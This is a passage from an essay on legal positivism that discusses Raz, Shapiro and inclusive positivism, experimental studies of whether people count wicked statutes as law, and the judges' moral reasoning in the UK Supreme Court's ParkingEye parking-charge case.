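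Waluchow accepts that authoritative directives replace reasons but denies that they replace all moral reasons. Raz also says that a directive replaces only some reasons. Suppose a parliament sets income tax at 20 per cent in a country whose constitution invalidates taxes that treat women unjustly. A taxpayer can ask whether the tax is unjust to women, and therefore invalid, without reopening the choice between 20 and 22 per cent, which the statute was supposed to settle.

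Raz has an answer to this. Under the dependence thesis, legislators should consider every reason that applies to taxpayers, including reasons of equality, so on his view the constitutional test reopens part of their work. But another of his own examples limits this answer. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones by imagining a long sum of about thirty numbers. If only one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the addition. Someone can therefore reject a clear mistake without redoing the addition. By the same reasoning, statutes could still serve their purpose under a constitution that invalidated only glaring injustices, even though a lawyer would need moral judgment to recognise a glaring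 injustice.

Coleman replies by distinguishing what makes something law from how people learn of it. Few citizens know the tests officials use to identify law. They learn the law from websites, employers, police officers and solicitors, and repeating a rule requires no moral reasoning. A statute whose validity depends partly on a moral test can therefore guide people who have never heard of the test.

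The reply works well for a moral test that only keeps norms out, because most statutes pass and an ordinary reader can rely on the statute book. It works badly for a test that lets norms in. If a rule is law just because it is morally correct, and nobody has enacted, cited or decided it, people cannot learn of it from a website or solicitor unless somebody has done the moral reasoning. Once a court has done that reasoning and ruled, the rule has a source. Raz's argument is therefore strong against the view that unrecorded moral truths are law, but much weaker against constitutional limits such as Canada's.

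### What a moral word tells a judge to do

According to Adams, exclusive positivists read provisions like section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* as instructions to judges to make law using their own understanding of the moral standard.

Raz explained his version in "Incorporation by Law" (2004). He argued that morality applies to judges even without a statute, because they are human beings, so the puzzle is how law can exclude morality rather than how a legal system can bring it in, as inclusive positivists ask. A speed limit excludes it, for example, by stopping a magistrate from acquitting a driver who was doing 35 miles per hour safely on an empty road. On this account, section 62 does not need to add fairness to English law. It allows judges to act on considerations of fairness that the rules of contract would otherwise exclude, and it directs how they may apply them and to which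 contracts.

Raz also relied here on the comparison between moral standards and foreign law that exclusive positivists use against Dworkin. A court can apply a foreign rule without adopting it. Belgium adopted the French Civil Code by keeping it after independence in 1830, so when France rewrote its contract law in 2016, Belgian law stayed the same until Belgium changed it. An English court applying French law to a new French contract has to follow the rewritten version, although nobody in Britain enacted it, because it is applying another country's law. Raz holds that a court can likewise apply moral standards without making them part of the law.

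English procedure both supports and weakens the comparison. English courts generally treat foreign law as a matter of fact, which the parties prove through expert witnesses, and a judge's finding about French law does not bind later courts as precedent. This fits Raz's claim that French law remains outside English law. But judges treat fairness much more as a question for them to decide. The parties do not call expert witnesses on it, and a ruling that a term is unfair can bind later courts.

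Raz can explain the difference because he thinks section 62 also gives judges a power to develop English law. He calls it a directed power, meaning one that comes with a duty to use it for certain ends. Parliament may change the law for almost any reason, but a judge applying section 62 may change it only by deciding what is fair between traders and consumers, and she can fail in that duty. She therefore lacks the strong discretion that Dworkin ascribed to the positivist's judge. In *Office of Fair Trading v Ashbourne Management Services*, for example, the High Court decided in 2011, under regulations that the 2015 Act later replaced, that several standard gym agreements unfairly tied members in for more than a year. On Raz's account, the judge added to English law, and lawyers have since been able to look up the answer for agreements like those.

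Kuiper (2012), in *Understanding Fundamental Secondary Rules and the Inclusive/Exclusive Legal Positivism Debate*, argues that this commitment to directed powers removes the advantage exclusive positivism claims. Raz objected that people cannot use moral tests without redoing the weighing. Yet a gym member whose agreement differs from those in the 2011 case must do the same weighing to work out what a judge has a duty to decide. Describing the judge as making law helps her no more than describing the judge as finding it. This does not contradict Raz, who never said that the law had guided her on the point, but it means the two views explain equally well how useful section 62 is to her.

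### Rules that make no difference

Scott Shapiro offered a different argument for exclusive positivism in "On Hart's Way Out" (1998). He begins from the idea that law's function is to guide conduct by rules. A rule guides someone only if it can make a practical difference, meaning that she might have acted differently had she not appealed to it. She can learn from the rule what she must do, or the rule can give her a reason to do it.

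Suppose a legal system tells its judges to decide as morality requires whenever no statute applies. A landlord has kept a departing tenant's deposit without a good reason, and no statute covers deposits. The judge concludes that morality requires the landlord to return the money. An inclusive positivist may say that a rule about returning deposits was already law in that system because it was morally correct. Shapiro objects that this rule cannot guide the judge by being a rule, because it only repeats what morality requires. If she follows the general instruction, she will order the landlord to pay whether or not the rule counts as law. If she refuses, she has already disobeyed the general instruction.

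Unlike this rule, a statute can make a judge apply a standard she would not have chosen. If Parliament requires landlords to return deposits within ten days, a judge who would have accepted three weeks must enforce the ten-day limit.

Shapiro extended the argument to moral tests that only keep norms out. If a statute is valid only when it is just, a judge has to consider its justice before she can rely on it, and he thought the statute could then no longer guide her. Waluchow defended inclusive positivism against Shapiro in a 2000 article, and Shapiro's extension looks mistaken for the kind of test Waluchow has in mind. Justice usually permits more than one answer. A judge might think that any minimum wage between £11 and £14 an hour is just and that £13 would be best. If the statute sets £12, it passes her test and she enforces £12 instead of £13, so the statute has made a difference even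 though she checked its justice first.

In response to the part of the argument that succeeds, Coleman accepted that inclusive positivism conflicts with the demand that every law be able to make a practical difference, and he gave up the demand. Law as a whole may function to guide people even if some legal norms do not, just as a car is for driving although its ashtray does not help anyone drive. Shapiro can object that an ashtray still has a use, whereas a rule that cannot guide anyone is not really a rule.

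Shapiro's argument seems right about rules that are law purely because morality requires them, such as an extra rule about deposits. But it does not show that judges who follow the general instruction can identify the parties' legal rights without moral reasoning. The one instruction that everyone agrees is law may itself give the tenant a legal right to whatever morality requires her landlord to return. The landlord would then owe the deposit because of both a valid legal rule and a moral fact, much as an heir is owed $5,000 because of a will and a division.

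### How much law is left

The obvious drawback of the sources thesis is that it narrows what counts as law. Statutes and judgments are full of evaluative words such as "reasonable", "proportionate" and "undue", and drafters struggle to do without them. Schedule 2 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* lists terms that courts may regard as unfair, which looks like an attempt to replace fairness with something a lawyer can check. But one entry covers terms that make a consumer who pulls out of a contract pay "a disproportionately high sum", so if the law runs out wherever a lawyer has to evaluate something, it runs out there too.

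The difficulty is greater in criminal law. Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a British employer must protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breaking this duty is a crime. An employer might leave a circular saw unguarded, although a guard costs £20 and workers have already hurt themselves. Any safety inspector would say that he is breaking the law. If deciding what is reasonable takes evaluative argument, Raz seems to have to say that the law was unsettled on this point until a court ruled, and that the court then punished the employer under law it had just made.

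Raz accepted that courts often make law, and he thought the way people evaluate judges supports his view. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), he observed that people praise judges for legal learning and skill when the law is settled, and for wisdom or moral sensitivity when they develop it. He admitted that judges do not always separate the two activities and may do both in one judgment. The gap in the law also narrows as rulings accumulate. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is not "reasonably practicable" if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lawyers can look up that test, although applying "grossly disproportionate" also requires evaluation.

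He can also answer the charge of unfairness better here than in Elmer Palmer's case, because judges surprise people less when they fill in a standard that the statute contains than when they bring one from outside it. Elmer could not have learned from New York's statutes that a court would judge his claim by a moral maxim. But an employer who reads the 1974 Act knows that a court may judge his precautions by what is reasonable, and a gym owner who reads section 62 knows that it may judge the gym's terms by what is fair.

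These replies are adequate for disputed cases. When safety experts disagree about whether a costly precaution was reasonable, we can plausibly say that the court settled an open question. The unguarded saw remains awkward, because hardly anyone would say it was an open question whether the employer acted reasonably. Raz's best reply is that the law can sometimes settle a case even when it uses an evaluative word. Practically every competent speaker would call the employer's conduct unreasonable, and that is a social fact about how people use the word, which an observer could report without sharing their values. The law would then extend as far as that agreement does, and judges would make new law only in cases beyond it.

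This preserves most of what lawyers regard as law, but makes its boundary vague and liable to shift with opinion. It also means that everyone in a trade could be wrong about what was reasonable without being wrong about the law, which is harder to accept if a whole industry has grown used to a danger. To find the boundary, a lawyer will usually ask herself whether leaving the saw unguarded was reasonable and assume that other people would agree, rather than take a survey. According to the sources thesis, her moral sense is then only evidence of a social fact, much as a native speaker's ear is evidence of how other people talk.

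## Experiments on whether ordinary people treat law as moral by nature

Raz's best reply about the unguarded saw relies on how competent speakers use the word "reasonable". Legal philosophers appeal to usage of the word "law" in the same way. Raz rejected natural law theory partly because it "fails to explain correctly our ordinary concept of law", which in his view covers plenty of racist and oppressive laws. He also imagined a society of angels that has rules and institutions but no punishments, because angels never disobey. He thought everyone would recognise that it has a legal system. Shapiro wrote that a theory may lose credibility if it implies that the Nazis had no law. Dworkin, by contrast, thought we easily understand someone who says Nazi law was not really law.

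These are claims about what people think, but until recently the philosophers who made them relied mostly on their own intuitions. Researchers in experimental jurisprudence test such claims with the methods of psychology, describing imaginary cases to people and asking questions about them. They use people's judgments about these cases to identify the folk concept of law, meaning what people without legal training take law to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), many of them see their results as a supplement to philosophical argument, not a replacement for it.

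### A ban on interracial marriage

In *The Folk Concept of Law*, Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020) tested whether people think a wicked rule is less of a law than a good one. They expected to confirm the common assumption that ordinary people favour positivism.

They began with 218 students at Maynooth University in Ireland (one of their tables counts 230) who had not studied legal philosophy. The students read about Figuria, an imaginary industrial country with a law-abiding population. Its constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to make laws and does not mention individual rights. The assembly, motivated by a belief in white supremacy, follows the correct procedure and passes a statute that allows people to marry only within their own race. Figuria has no moral test of validity like the one that inclusive positivists find in Canada's Charter, so every positivist should say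 that the statute is as much a law as any other.

The students rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first was that there is a sense in which the statute is law, and the second was that, when you think about what it really means to be a law, the statute is not truly one. Agreement with the first averaged 4.16, statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint of 4. Agreement with the second averaged 4.50, slightly but reliably above the midpoint. Half of the students also rated the ban's morality, and those who condemned it more strongly were somewhat more likely to deny that it was truly law.

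In a second experiment, 172 more Maynooth students each judged one wicked statute and one harmless one. The wicked statutes banned interracial marriage, denied property to women, required the sterilisation of people with below-average intelligence, or abolished public healthcare. The harmless ones included a theory exam for drivers and a ban on flammable nightclothes for children. The wicked statutes averaged 3.76 for being law in some sense, compared with 5.16 for the harmless ones. They averaged 4.74 for not truly being law, compared with 3.74 for the harmless ones.

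The wickedness of the statutes clearly affected the students' answers, but the last figure is odd. A statute requiring drivers to take an exam is a plain example of law, yet the students only weakly rejected the claim that such statutes are not truly law. Some of their agreement that the wicked statutes are not truly law may therefore come from the phrase "truly a law" and not from the wickedness.

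Flanagan and Hannikainen also sorted people by their pairs of answers. Across the two student experiments, 26 per cent gave the positivist pair, agreeing that the wicked statute was law in some sense and rejecting the claim that it was not truly law. Another 35 per cent said it was not law in any sense, and 30 per cent said it was law in one sense but not truly law. The other 10 per cent gave a pair that could not be interpreted. The researchers concluded that 64.4 per cent rejected the view that law is ultimately a matter of social fact. In their view, positivists rather than natural law theorists now have to explain why ordinary people disagree with them.

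The 64.4 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the four possible pairs of answers counted against positivism, so random answers would have produced about 50 per cent. The students weren't answering at random, though, or about a quarter of them would have given the uninterpretable pair.

For a third experiment, the researchers recruited 300 people from an online panel, half on the political left and half on the right. They judged divisive statutes that either criminalised or decriminalised immigration, assisted suicide, recreational drugs or prostitution. This time 57 per cent gave the positivist pair of answers, and neither side denied that a statute was law because it offended their politics. On this evidence, only gross injustice reduces a statute's standing as law, and Welsh drivers who resent the 20 mph limit would still call it fully law. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch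 took a similar position in 1946, after the fall of the Nazis. He thought that enacted law generally takes precedence even when it is unjust, but that a statute which deliberately betrays equality lacks the very nature of law.

### Scientists, second cousins and laws

The people who said that the marriage ban was law in one sense but not truly law were drawing a distinction that people also draw about other things. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described dual character concepts, which have two separate tests for membership, one based on concrete features and the other on an underlying value. For example, a researcher may run experiments for a living but have no interest in what they show. Most people agree that she is clearly a scientist in one sense, but that, if you think about what it really means to be a scientist, she is not one at all. They don't say this about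 second cousins, since two people with the right ancestors are second cousins even if they feel no warmth for each other.

Courage differs from both because it is what philosophers call a thick concept, with a single test that combines fact and value. A man who risks his life to murder civilians is not courageous in any sense. If law is like courage, the marriage ban is not law in any sense either. But if law is like being a scientist, a person can consistently call the ban a law and deny that it is truly one.

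Flanagan and Hannikainen asked the Maynooth students directly whether it sounds natural or weird to say that something is clearly a law in one sense but ultimately not a law at all. 36 per cent found it natural and 38 per cent found it weird. When the same sentence was about a screensaver, only 16 per cent found it natural and roughly two-thirds found it weird.

A dual character concept usually works in both directions, so a police officer with a deep curiosity about nature may be a true scientist even though nobody ever employed him as one. If law were fully like this, conduct could be truly illegal even though nobody had ever banned it. Hardly any modern legal philosopher believes that, but Cicero held that whatever is just is always the true law, and that no written enactment can create or repeal it.

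Flanagan and de Almeida (2024), in *Lawful, but Not Really*, tested Cicero's view on 390 people from an online panel. Some read that Figuria's assembly had lifted a ban on certain conduct, and others read that the conduct had never been banned. The conduct was either wicked, such as a man's sexual violence against his wife, or morally neutral, such as driving on a licence more than a year old. In every case people could do it without fear of prosecution. Participants chose whether to say that the conduct is lawful in Figuria, that it is not lawful, or that it is clearly lawful in a sense but ultimately not lawful at all.

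For neutral conduct, 84 per cent of answers were simply "lawful" and 10 per cent were the two-sense answer. For wicked conduct, 55 per cent were simply "lawful" and 36 per cent were the two-sense answer. People gave the two-sense answer about wicked conduct roughly as often when the assembly had never banned it as when it had lifted a ban, as Cicero's view predicts.

Flanagan and de Almeida say that most people consider law to be more than a matter of political circumstance. Each participant judged three scenarios, and the figures support this claim only if anyone who departed from plain "lawful" even once is counted as rejecting positivism. Of those who judged wicked conduct, 59 per cent did so, but some may have done it through a single careless answer. The researchers acknowledge that random answers would exaggerate the result, but think there were few of them. The positivist answer was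 the most common consistent one, with 41 per cent choosing "lawful" all three times and 23 per cent choosing the two-sense answer all three times. Nearly a third changed their answer between scenarios.

### Questions that change the answers

In an earlier draft of the same paper, participants filled in the blanks in two sentences, one about whether there is a sense in which the conduct is lawful and the other about whether it is truly lawful. A reviewer suspected that this format could not tell dual character concepts from single ones, and the researchers confirmed this by testing it on concepts whose character they already knew. They then switched to the choice between three statements, which did separate the concepts of scientist and artist from those of bus driver and waiter.

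Flanagan and Hannikainen's question about the marriage ban had much the same two-part form. They compared "law" with "screensaver" only when they asked how natural a sentence sounded, so their figure of 30 per cent for two-sense answers may be too high. In the student experiments, the largest group denied that a wicked rule is law in any sense. Under the new question, only 3.5 per cent of the people who judged wicked conduct chose "not lawful" every time. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since one asked about a statute and the other about conduct, but a basic feature of a shared concept should be less affected by such a change.

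Other philosophers doubt that dual character concepts are a distinct category. Jonathan Phillips and David Plunkett argued in 2023 that, with enough prompting, people will use two-sense language about concepts that supposedly have a single character, and vice versa. Flanagan and de Almeida answer that they wanted to know how people represent law spontaneously, so they prompted participants as little as possible. That aim is reasonable, but they gave participants three options, including a carefully worded two-sense sentence, and this is already a prompt to some degree.

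In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Emad Atiq raises two further doubts about the marriage-ban study. Participants may have given the answers they thought respectable, or they may have condemned the ban in the only way the questions allowed. Both teams checked for something like the second problem by letting half of their participants say separately that the statute or conduct was immoral. Having this option made no difference to participants' answers about law.

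Atiq also objects that participants may have judged the statute by their own country's legal system instead of Figuria's. Irish courts can strike down statutes that breach constitutional rights, so an Irish student who thought the marriage ban invalid might have been describing Irish law correctly, and that answer would not be evidence against positivism. Flanagan and de Almeida tried to prevent this by putting the words "In Figuria" into each answer, and participants still gave many more two-sense answers for wicked conduct than for neutral conduct.

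### Laws that contradict each other

Fuller thought that law had a moral side of another kind, eight principles that he called the inner morality of law. Laws must be general, public, intelligible, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey. They must govern future conduct, not past conduct, and officials must enforce them as announced. In Fuller's view, a system that failed totally on any one of these principles was not a legal system. Positivists replied that the principles only make law effective, as sharpness makes a knife effective, and are not specially moral.

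Donelson and Hannikainen (2020), in *Fuller and the Folk*, asked American adults without legal training about Fuller's eight principles of legality. One group said whether actual laws follow them. Another group imagined newly discovered societies and said whether laws there must follow them. Agreement averaged 50 per cent for actual laws and 58 per cent for what laws must be. The second figure should not be higher, because whatever must be true of all laws is also true of actual ones. The gap was larger among 73 members of American bar associations, at 47 per cent for actual laws and 67 per cent for what laws must be. Hannikainen and colleagues later found the same pattern in 11 countries.

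People thus seem to say that law must have features that actual laws lack. But in Donelson and Hannikainen's experiment different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. When the researchers put both questions to the same people, the pattern reversed. Agreement was 58 per cent for the claim that actual laws have these features and 48 per cent for the claim that laws must have them. These people seem to have noticed the tension and given up the claim that law must have these features.

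Concrete examples also weakened support for Fuller. Asked in general terms whether laws must satisfy his principles, people agreed about 67 per cent of the time. The researchers then described particular rules that broke those principles, and people denied that such rules were truly laws only 21 per cent of the time. In one example, a legislature forbids driving on a highway above 80 kilometres an hour or below 85, so that every driver gets a ticket and the state collects more money.

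Donelson later suggested that people may be using a dual character concept here too. A contradictory statute would be a law in the concrete sense but not in the deeper one. People asked what law must be would think of the deeper sense, and people asked about existing laws would think of the concrete one. Flanagan and de Almeida tested this on 299 people, using statutes that were contradictory, unintelligible or enforced differently from their text. In about 38 per cent of answers, participants judged that the statute was law in one sense but ultimately not a law. In 36 per cent they judged that it was not a law, and in 26 per cent that it was.

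These results are hard to reconcile with Donelson and Hannikainen's, in which most people called defective rules truly laws. The two studies covered different principles and recruited different people, but the number of answer options probably explains part of the gap. Answers about the comparison statutes, which had no defect, also suggest this. One set a minimum highway speed of 25 miles an hour and a maximum of 75. Yet 46 per cent of answers about these statutes were that the statute was not a law, either altogether or in the deeper sense. Flanagan and de Almeida wonder whether people suspected a trick question. If people did, this would also have raised the number of two-sense answers about the defective statutes.

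### Judging whether someone broke a rule

Identifying the law also involves working out what a rule requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2020 experiment on this by Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida, which used a rule against vehicles in the park whose likely purpose is to keep visitors safe. A car driven through the park at full speed breaks both the rule's words and its purpose. A working truck displayed on a pedestal as a monument breaks only the words, and a person walking around swinging a chainsaw breaks only the purpose. Participants were most likely to say that the driver had violated the rule, less likely to say that whoever mounted the truck had, and less likely still to say that the person with the chainsaw had. Hardly anyone said that a person walking calmly had violated it.

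People use both a rule's words and its purpose, but the words count for more. Readers can take account of a purpose without approving of it, but Flanagan and colleagues found in 2023 that morally good purposes affected people's decisions about whether someone had broken a rule much more than bad ones did. This finding suggests that people are more likely to say someone broke a rule by defeating its purpose if the purpose was to protect children than if it was to keep out a despised minority.

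This is better evidence that moral judgment enters into identifying the law than the experiments on wicked statutes, because the answers don't depend on what participants understand by "truly a law". But purpose had more influence when people had to answer quickly. A positivist can say that moral sympathy shapes a first reaction, which careful readers then correct. Dworkin could say that the quick answer shows how people really understand rules. The experiments cannot settle which explanation is right, because that depends on a prior judgment about which answer is better.

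Lawyers give even more weight to a rule's words than other people do. Paying people without legal training to give matching answers can produce the same effect. This fits Raz's account of why law needs sources. People who want to agree with strangers about what a rule requires do better to rely on its words than on their own view of what would be good.

In *The burning armchair*, Flanagan (2023) offers another explanation, that legal careers attract people who already think this way. He also cites some early evidence from Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2023) that, when applying precedents, professional judges may be more easily swayed by a sympathetic litigant than law students are. If that holds up, long practice does not necessarily make people less responsive to the merits of a case.

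### Whether anyone should listen to ordinary people

Himma published a long critique of this research in 2023. He argued that a competent speaker need only be able to apply a word in obvious cases. Hard cases call for reflection on the nature of the thing, which philosophers and lawyers are trained to do, so he saw no reason why a poll should ever override their judgment. Flanagan replied in *The burning armchair*.

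Flanagan answers that philosophers' agreement may show only that departments teach students to share their seniors' intuitions. Geographers can point to accurate predictions to show that their training works, but philosophers of law have no such record. He adds that we can't rely on lawyers to tell us what law is, because we need some idea of law before we can tell who is a lawyer. His point about philosophers is fair, but the one about lawyers proves little. Positivists and natural law theorists agree about who is a barrister in Dublin, so a researcher can find barristers without first deciding whether law is moral.

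Himma also thought that lexicographers had already done the empirical work, and reported that none of the dictionaries he consulted recorded an evaluative use of "law". Flanagan replies, convincingly, that a dictionary lists the features that best help a reader pick something out. The entry for "scientist", for example, mentions studying science and having a job in research or teaching but not curiosity, although experiments show that people care about that too.

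Himma and Flanagan also disagreed about how much participants should know. Himma wanted them to understand all the relevant implications of an answer before giving it. Flanagan objected that a lesson in legal theory would tell people which answer the experts wanted, so the experiment would measure the effect of the lesson. He is right about lessons, but Donelson and Hannikainen found a neutral way to make people consider implications. They asked the same participants both questions about Fuller's principles, and the answers changed. This gives Himma some reason to doubt that people's first answers reflect their considered views.

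Himma wanted far more agreement among participants before inferring anything about a shared concept. Flanagan points out that Himma had overlooked the later experiments and the 64.4 per cent figure they produced. But that figure combines people who think a wicked statute is not law at all with people who think it clearly is law in one sense. Flanagan accepts that students and online panels may not represent the public, and he wants studies with nationally representative samples.

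### What the answers are evidence of

After these experiments, positivists can't simply assert that everyone shares their concept of law, because about 45 per cent of answers about wicked conduct conflicted with it even under the more careful question. Natural law theorists can't assert that everyone shares theirs either, since historians, like most other people, still write of Hitler's Nuremberg Laws and the Jim Crow laws of the American South, and nobody accuses them of misusing the word.

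If better studies did find that a large majority deny that wicked statutes are truly law, positivists would have to explain that finding. They could say that people use "not truly a law" to mean that nobody has to obey the statute, and most positivists agree that wicked laws can fail to deserve obedience. The experimenters' check on moral disapproval doesn't rule out this explanation, because they asked some participants whether the marriage ban was immoral but not whether the people of Figuria had a duty to comply with it.

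Evidence of what people think law is does not establish what law is, just as whales were mammals even when people classed them as fish. Law is a human institution, so what people think of it could matter more, much as money depends on people treating it as money. On Hart's theory, however, the attitudes that matter most are those of officials, and citizens need only obey. Jiménez once made a similar objection to experimental work, arguing that the concept of law belongs to legal officials and not to the public, though Flanagan notes that he has since moderated this view. If Hart's theory is correct, a study of judges would be more informative than one of students, and anyone who rejects the theory needs another reason to treat public opinion as part of what makes law.

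Even the two-sense answers give positivists some support. A person who says that the marriage ban is clearly law in a sense has relied on facts in the story, namely that the assembly had the power to legislate and followed the correct procedure. Her moral judgment affects only whether she calls the ban truly law. A lawyer in Figuria would need only the first sense to advise an interracial couple that the state will not recognise their marriage. Dworkin would answer that the ban is law in his preinterpretive sense, and that the couple's rights are still open to argument.

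Professional philosophers are divided too. Atiq compares the Maynooth results with a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Of the 621 philosophers who answered the question, 244 accepted or leaned towards positivism, 278 rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it, and 99 preferred some other view. Atiq thinks that something about the concept of law must explain why the disagreement persists among philosophers and ordinary people alike. If the word "law" does have two senses, that could be part of the explanation, since two people could have different senses in mind and each describe theirs correctly.

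## Moral reasoning under legal constraint and free ethical judgment

English judges have to apply a statute that contains the word "unfair", and they can't do so without forming some view about fairness, whatever ordinary people mean by "law". Positivists and Dworkin agree on that, but they disagree about whether a judge who forms such a view is identifying the law. It helps to ask first how much her reasoning differs from anyone else's reasoning about what is fair. The Supreme Court's decision about the retail car park is useful here because seven judges considered the same word on the same facts, and one disagreed with the rest.

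### An £85 parking charge

On 15 April 2013, Mr Beavis parked at the Riverside Retail Park in Chelmsford. About 20 large signs announced that drivers could park free for two hours and would owe £85 if they broke the rules. He stayed for two hours and 56 minutes. ParkingEye, which managed the car park, demanded the £85, or £50 if he paid within a fortnight, and sued when he ignored its letters.

Mr Beavis argued that the charge was a penalty, which English courts do not enforce, and an unfair term under the *Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts Regulations 1999*. He lost in the county court and the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court then ruled against him by six votes to one, according to its press summary, *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015), which is named after another appeal in the same judgment.

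Section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has since replaced the test in the Regulations with an almost identical one. The main difference is that the Regulations covered only terms that the consumer had not individually negotiated. The Child Poverty Action Group's guide, also called *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, notes that decisions under the earlier regulations are still relevant.

### Five constraints on the judge

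A friend of Mr Beavis might wonder whether it is fair that he should pay the charge. A judge considering the same charge faces five constraints that the friend does not. Her question comes from a legal source, the law bars her from considering some reasons, precedent limits her answers, her role requires her to follow rules about who must prove what, and a higher court can correct her.

The friend can choose her own question, such as whether Mr Beavis deserved the charge or whether ParkingEye makes too much money. The judge has to ask whether the term, contrary to good faith, causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Under section 62(5) of the Act, she must consider the subject matter of the contract, its other terms and the circumstances when the consumer agreed to it. If a long queue at the till delayed Mr Beavis, the judge can take that into account only as the sort of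 thing that might happen to any driver. The friend can therefore think it mean to pursue him and still accept that the term is not unfair in the legal sense.

The judge cannot rely on some reasons that matter to the friend. The friend might call a car park unfair because it charges £20 an hour, but under the Regulations a court could not hold a plainly worded price unfair on the ground that it was too high for what the customer received. If ParkingEye had sold a third hour for £85, Mr Beavis would have had a much weaker case.

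Precedent had also settled part of what "good faith" meant. In *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it depends on whether the supplier, dealing fairly, could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. A judge who thinks good faith is really about honesty still has to use this test. In Caputo's (2026) account of ordinary judging in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, precedent stops a judge from departing too far from earlier decisions, but when several rules fit those decisions equally well, she chooses among them by considerations such as justice or policy.

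The friend can say that she doesn't know, but the judge must decide for one side, usually on the evidence that the parties chose to bring. If that evidence is inconclusive, rules about the burden of proof determine who loses. A higher court can replace the judge's answer with its own, so she has to give reasons that other judges can check. People can argue with the friend, but nobody has authority to replace her conclusion.

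These constraints narrow the moral question without removing it. Similarly, an examiner marking essays has a set question, a marking scheme and a second marker, but she still has to judge whether an argument is good.

### From the Regulations to the result

The National Archives publishes the full judgment, so readers can find the points where the judges needed a moral view. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption wrote the main opinion.

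The judges first asked whether the Regulations allowed them to review the charge. Answering this required no moral judgment. The £85 was a charge for breaking the contract rather than the price of extra time, because drivers also owed it for parking outside a marked bay, and the signs did not offer extra time for sale. The court could therefore review it.

They then tested whether the term caused an imbalance by comparing Mr Beavis's position with what it would have been without the term. He would have owed the landowner damages for trespass, limited to the value of occupying the space, and owed ParkingEye nothing. Lord Toulson, who dissented, agreed that the charge created a significant imbalance. A lawyer could reach this conclusion by research, with a little judgment about the word "significant".

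The judges did need a moral view to decide whether the imbalance was contrary to good faith. They held that it was not, because ParkingEye and the landowner had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave within two hours. The landowner's wish to free spaces for other shoppers is a social fact, but whether it could properly pursue that aim by charging drivers far more than any loss they caused is a moral question.

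Whether £85 was more than necessary is mostly a factual question that depends on how many drivers a smaller charge would have deterred. Nobody had produced evidence on this. The judges saw no reason to think the amount too high, and noted that local authorities charged broadly similar sums. Official guidelines for councils outside London recommended £50 or £70, depending on the offence. The judges accepted that the comparison could not prove good faith, but thought it supported ParkingEye's case. A common practice can be unfair, so a judge who counts it in a supplier's favour is already making a modest moral judgment.

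The judges treated the test from *Aziz* as objective, although it looks like a prediction about how a driver would have bargained. They asked what a reasonable motorist would have accepted, and answered that such a motorist "would have agreed to objectively reasonable terms" and that these terms were reasonable. The imaginary motorist adds little here, because the judges decided whether the terms were reasonable and attributed the conclusion to him. Judge Earl used an imagined upright lawmaker in much the same way when deciding on Elmer Palmer's inheritance.

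The judges also had to decide who should bear the risk of delay. Mr Beavis's lawyers objected that a driver who was one minute late, perhaps through no fault of his own, owed the full £85. The judges replied that drivers can allow for delays, and that all Mr Beavis needed was a watch. His lawyers also objected that fewer than one driver in 200 paid for everyone's free parking. The judges thought this could not make the charge unfair if a reasonable motorist would accept it. These are moral views about who should bear a cost, and a thoughtful person could reject them. In his separate opinion, Lord Hodge wrote that the test for a penalty, whether the charge was exorbitant, was "ultimately a value judgment by the court".

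### Lord Toulson's dissent

Lord Toulson thought that the majority had asked whether they themselves found the term reasonable, when they should have asked whether ParkingEye could reasonably assume that a driver would have agreed to it. He held that the European directive behind the Regulations is based on the idea that consumers need special protection, so the supplier has to justify the assumption with evidence. ParkingEye had offered no evidence that the car park could not work without the charge, and many supermarkets manage without one.

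Toulson imagined a driver negotiating with a competent lawyer's help. The lawyer would at least have asked ParkingEye to commit itself to its trade association's code of practice, which requires a reasonable period for drivers to leave. The majority had answered that the code bound ParkingEye in practice, because the company could not get drivers' addresses from the licensing agency without following it. But Toulson thought it mattered that the code was not part of the contract.

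Part of Toulson's disagreement was moral. He considered £85 a substantial sum, when the basic state pension was £115 a week, and he thought the term harsh because it made no allowance for queues, disability or a shopper who comes back for something left behind. But his point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on these judgments. If he was right about the burden, a judge who could not decide whether the charge was fair would have to find for Mr Beavis. He also thought the test was too uncertain for the European law to be safely treated as clear. At the time, the Court of Justice had the last word on what the directive meant.

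### The same judgment on three theories

An exclusive positivist would say that the Regulations gave judges a directed power to decide which terms were unfair, and that before the litigation the law had not settled whether a charge like this one bound a driver. Adams explains that Raz would give people like Mr Beavis a right to go to court and demand that judges use such a power properly. Adams objects that this turns a right not to be bound by unfair terms into a right to a procedure.

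He also asks what happens when a ruling contains moral language. The majority relied on ideas such as a legitimate interest and a reasonable motorist. The ruling settles the case of a shopper who overstays two free hours under clear signs and owes £85. If a hospital charged late visitors £150, a judge who applied the same ideas would have to make a new evaluation of that charge. An exclusive positivist should say that the decision made law for cases close to its facts and left many other cases open.

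According to inclusive positivism, the United Kingdom had made the binding force of a consumer term depend partly on whether the term is fair. If the charge was fair, Mr Beavis owed £85 from the moment he overstayed, and the six judges who ruled against him discovered this. If it was unfair, Toulson was right about the law and the other six were wrong, although their decision still binds lower courts.

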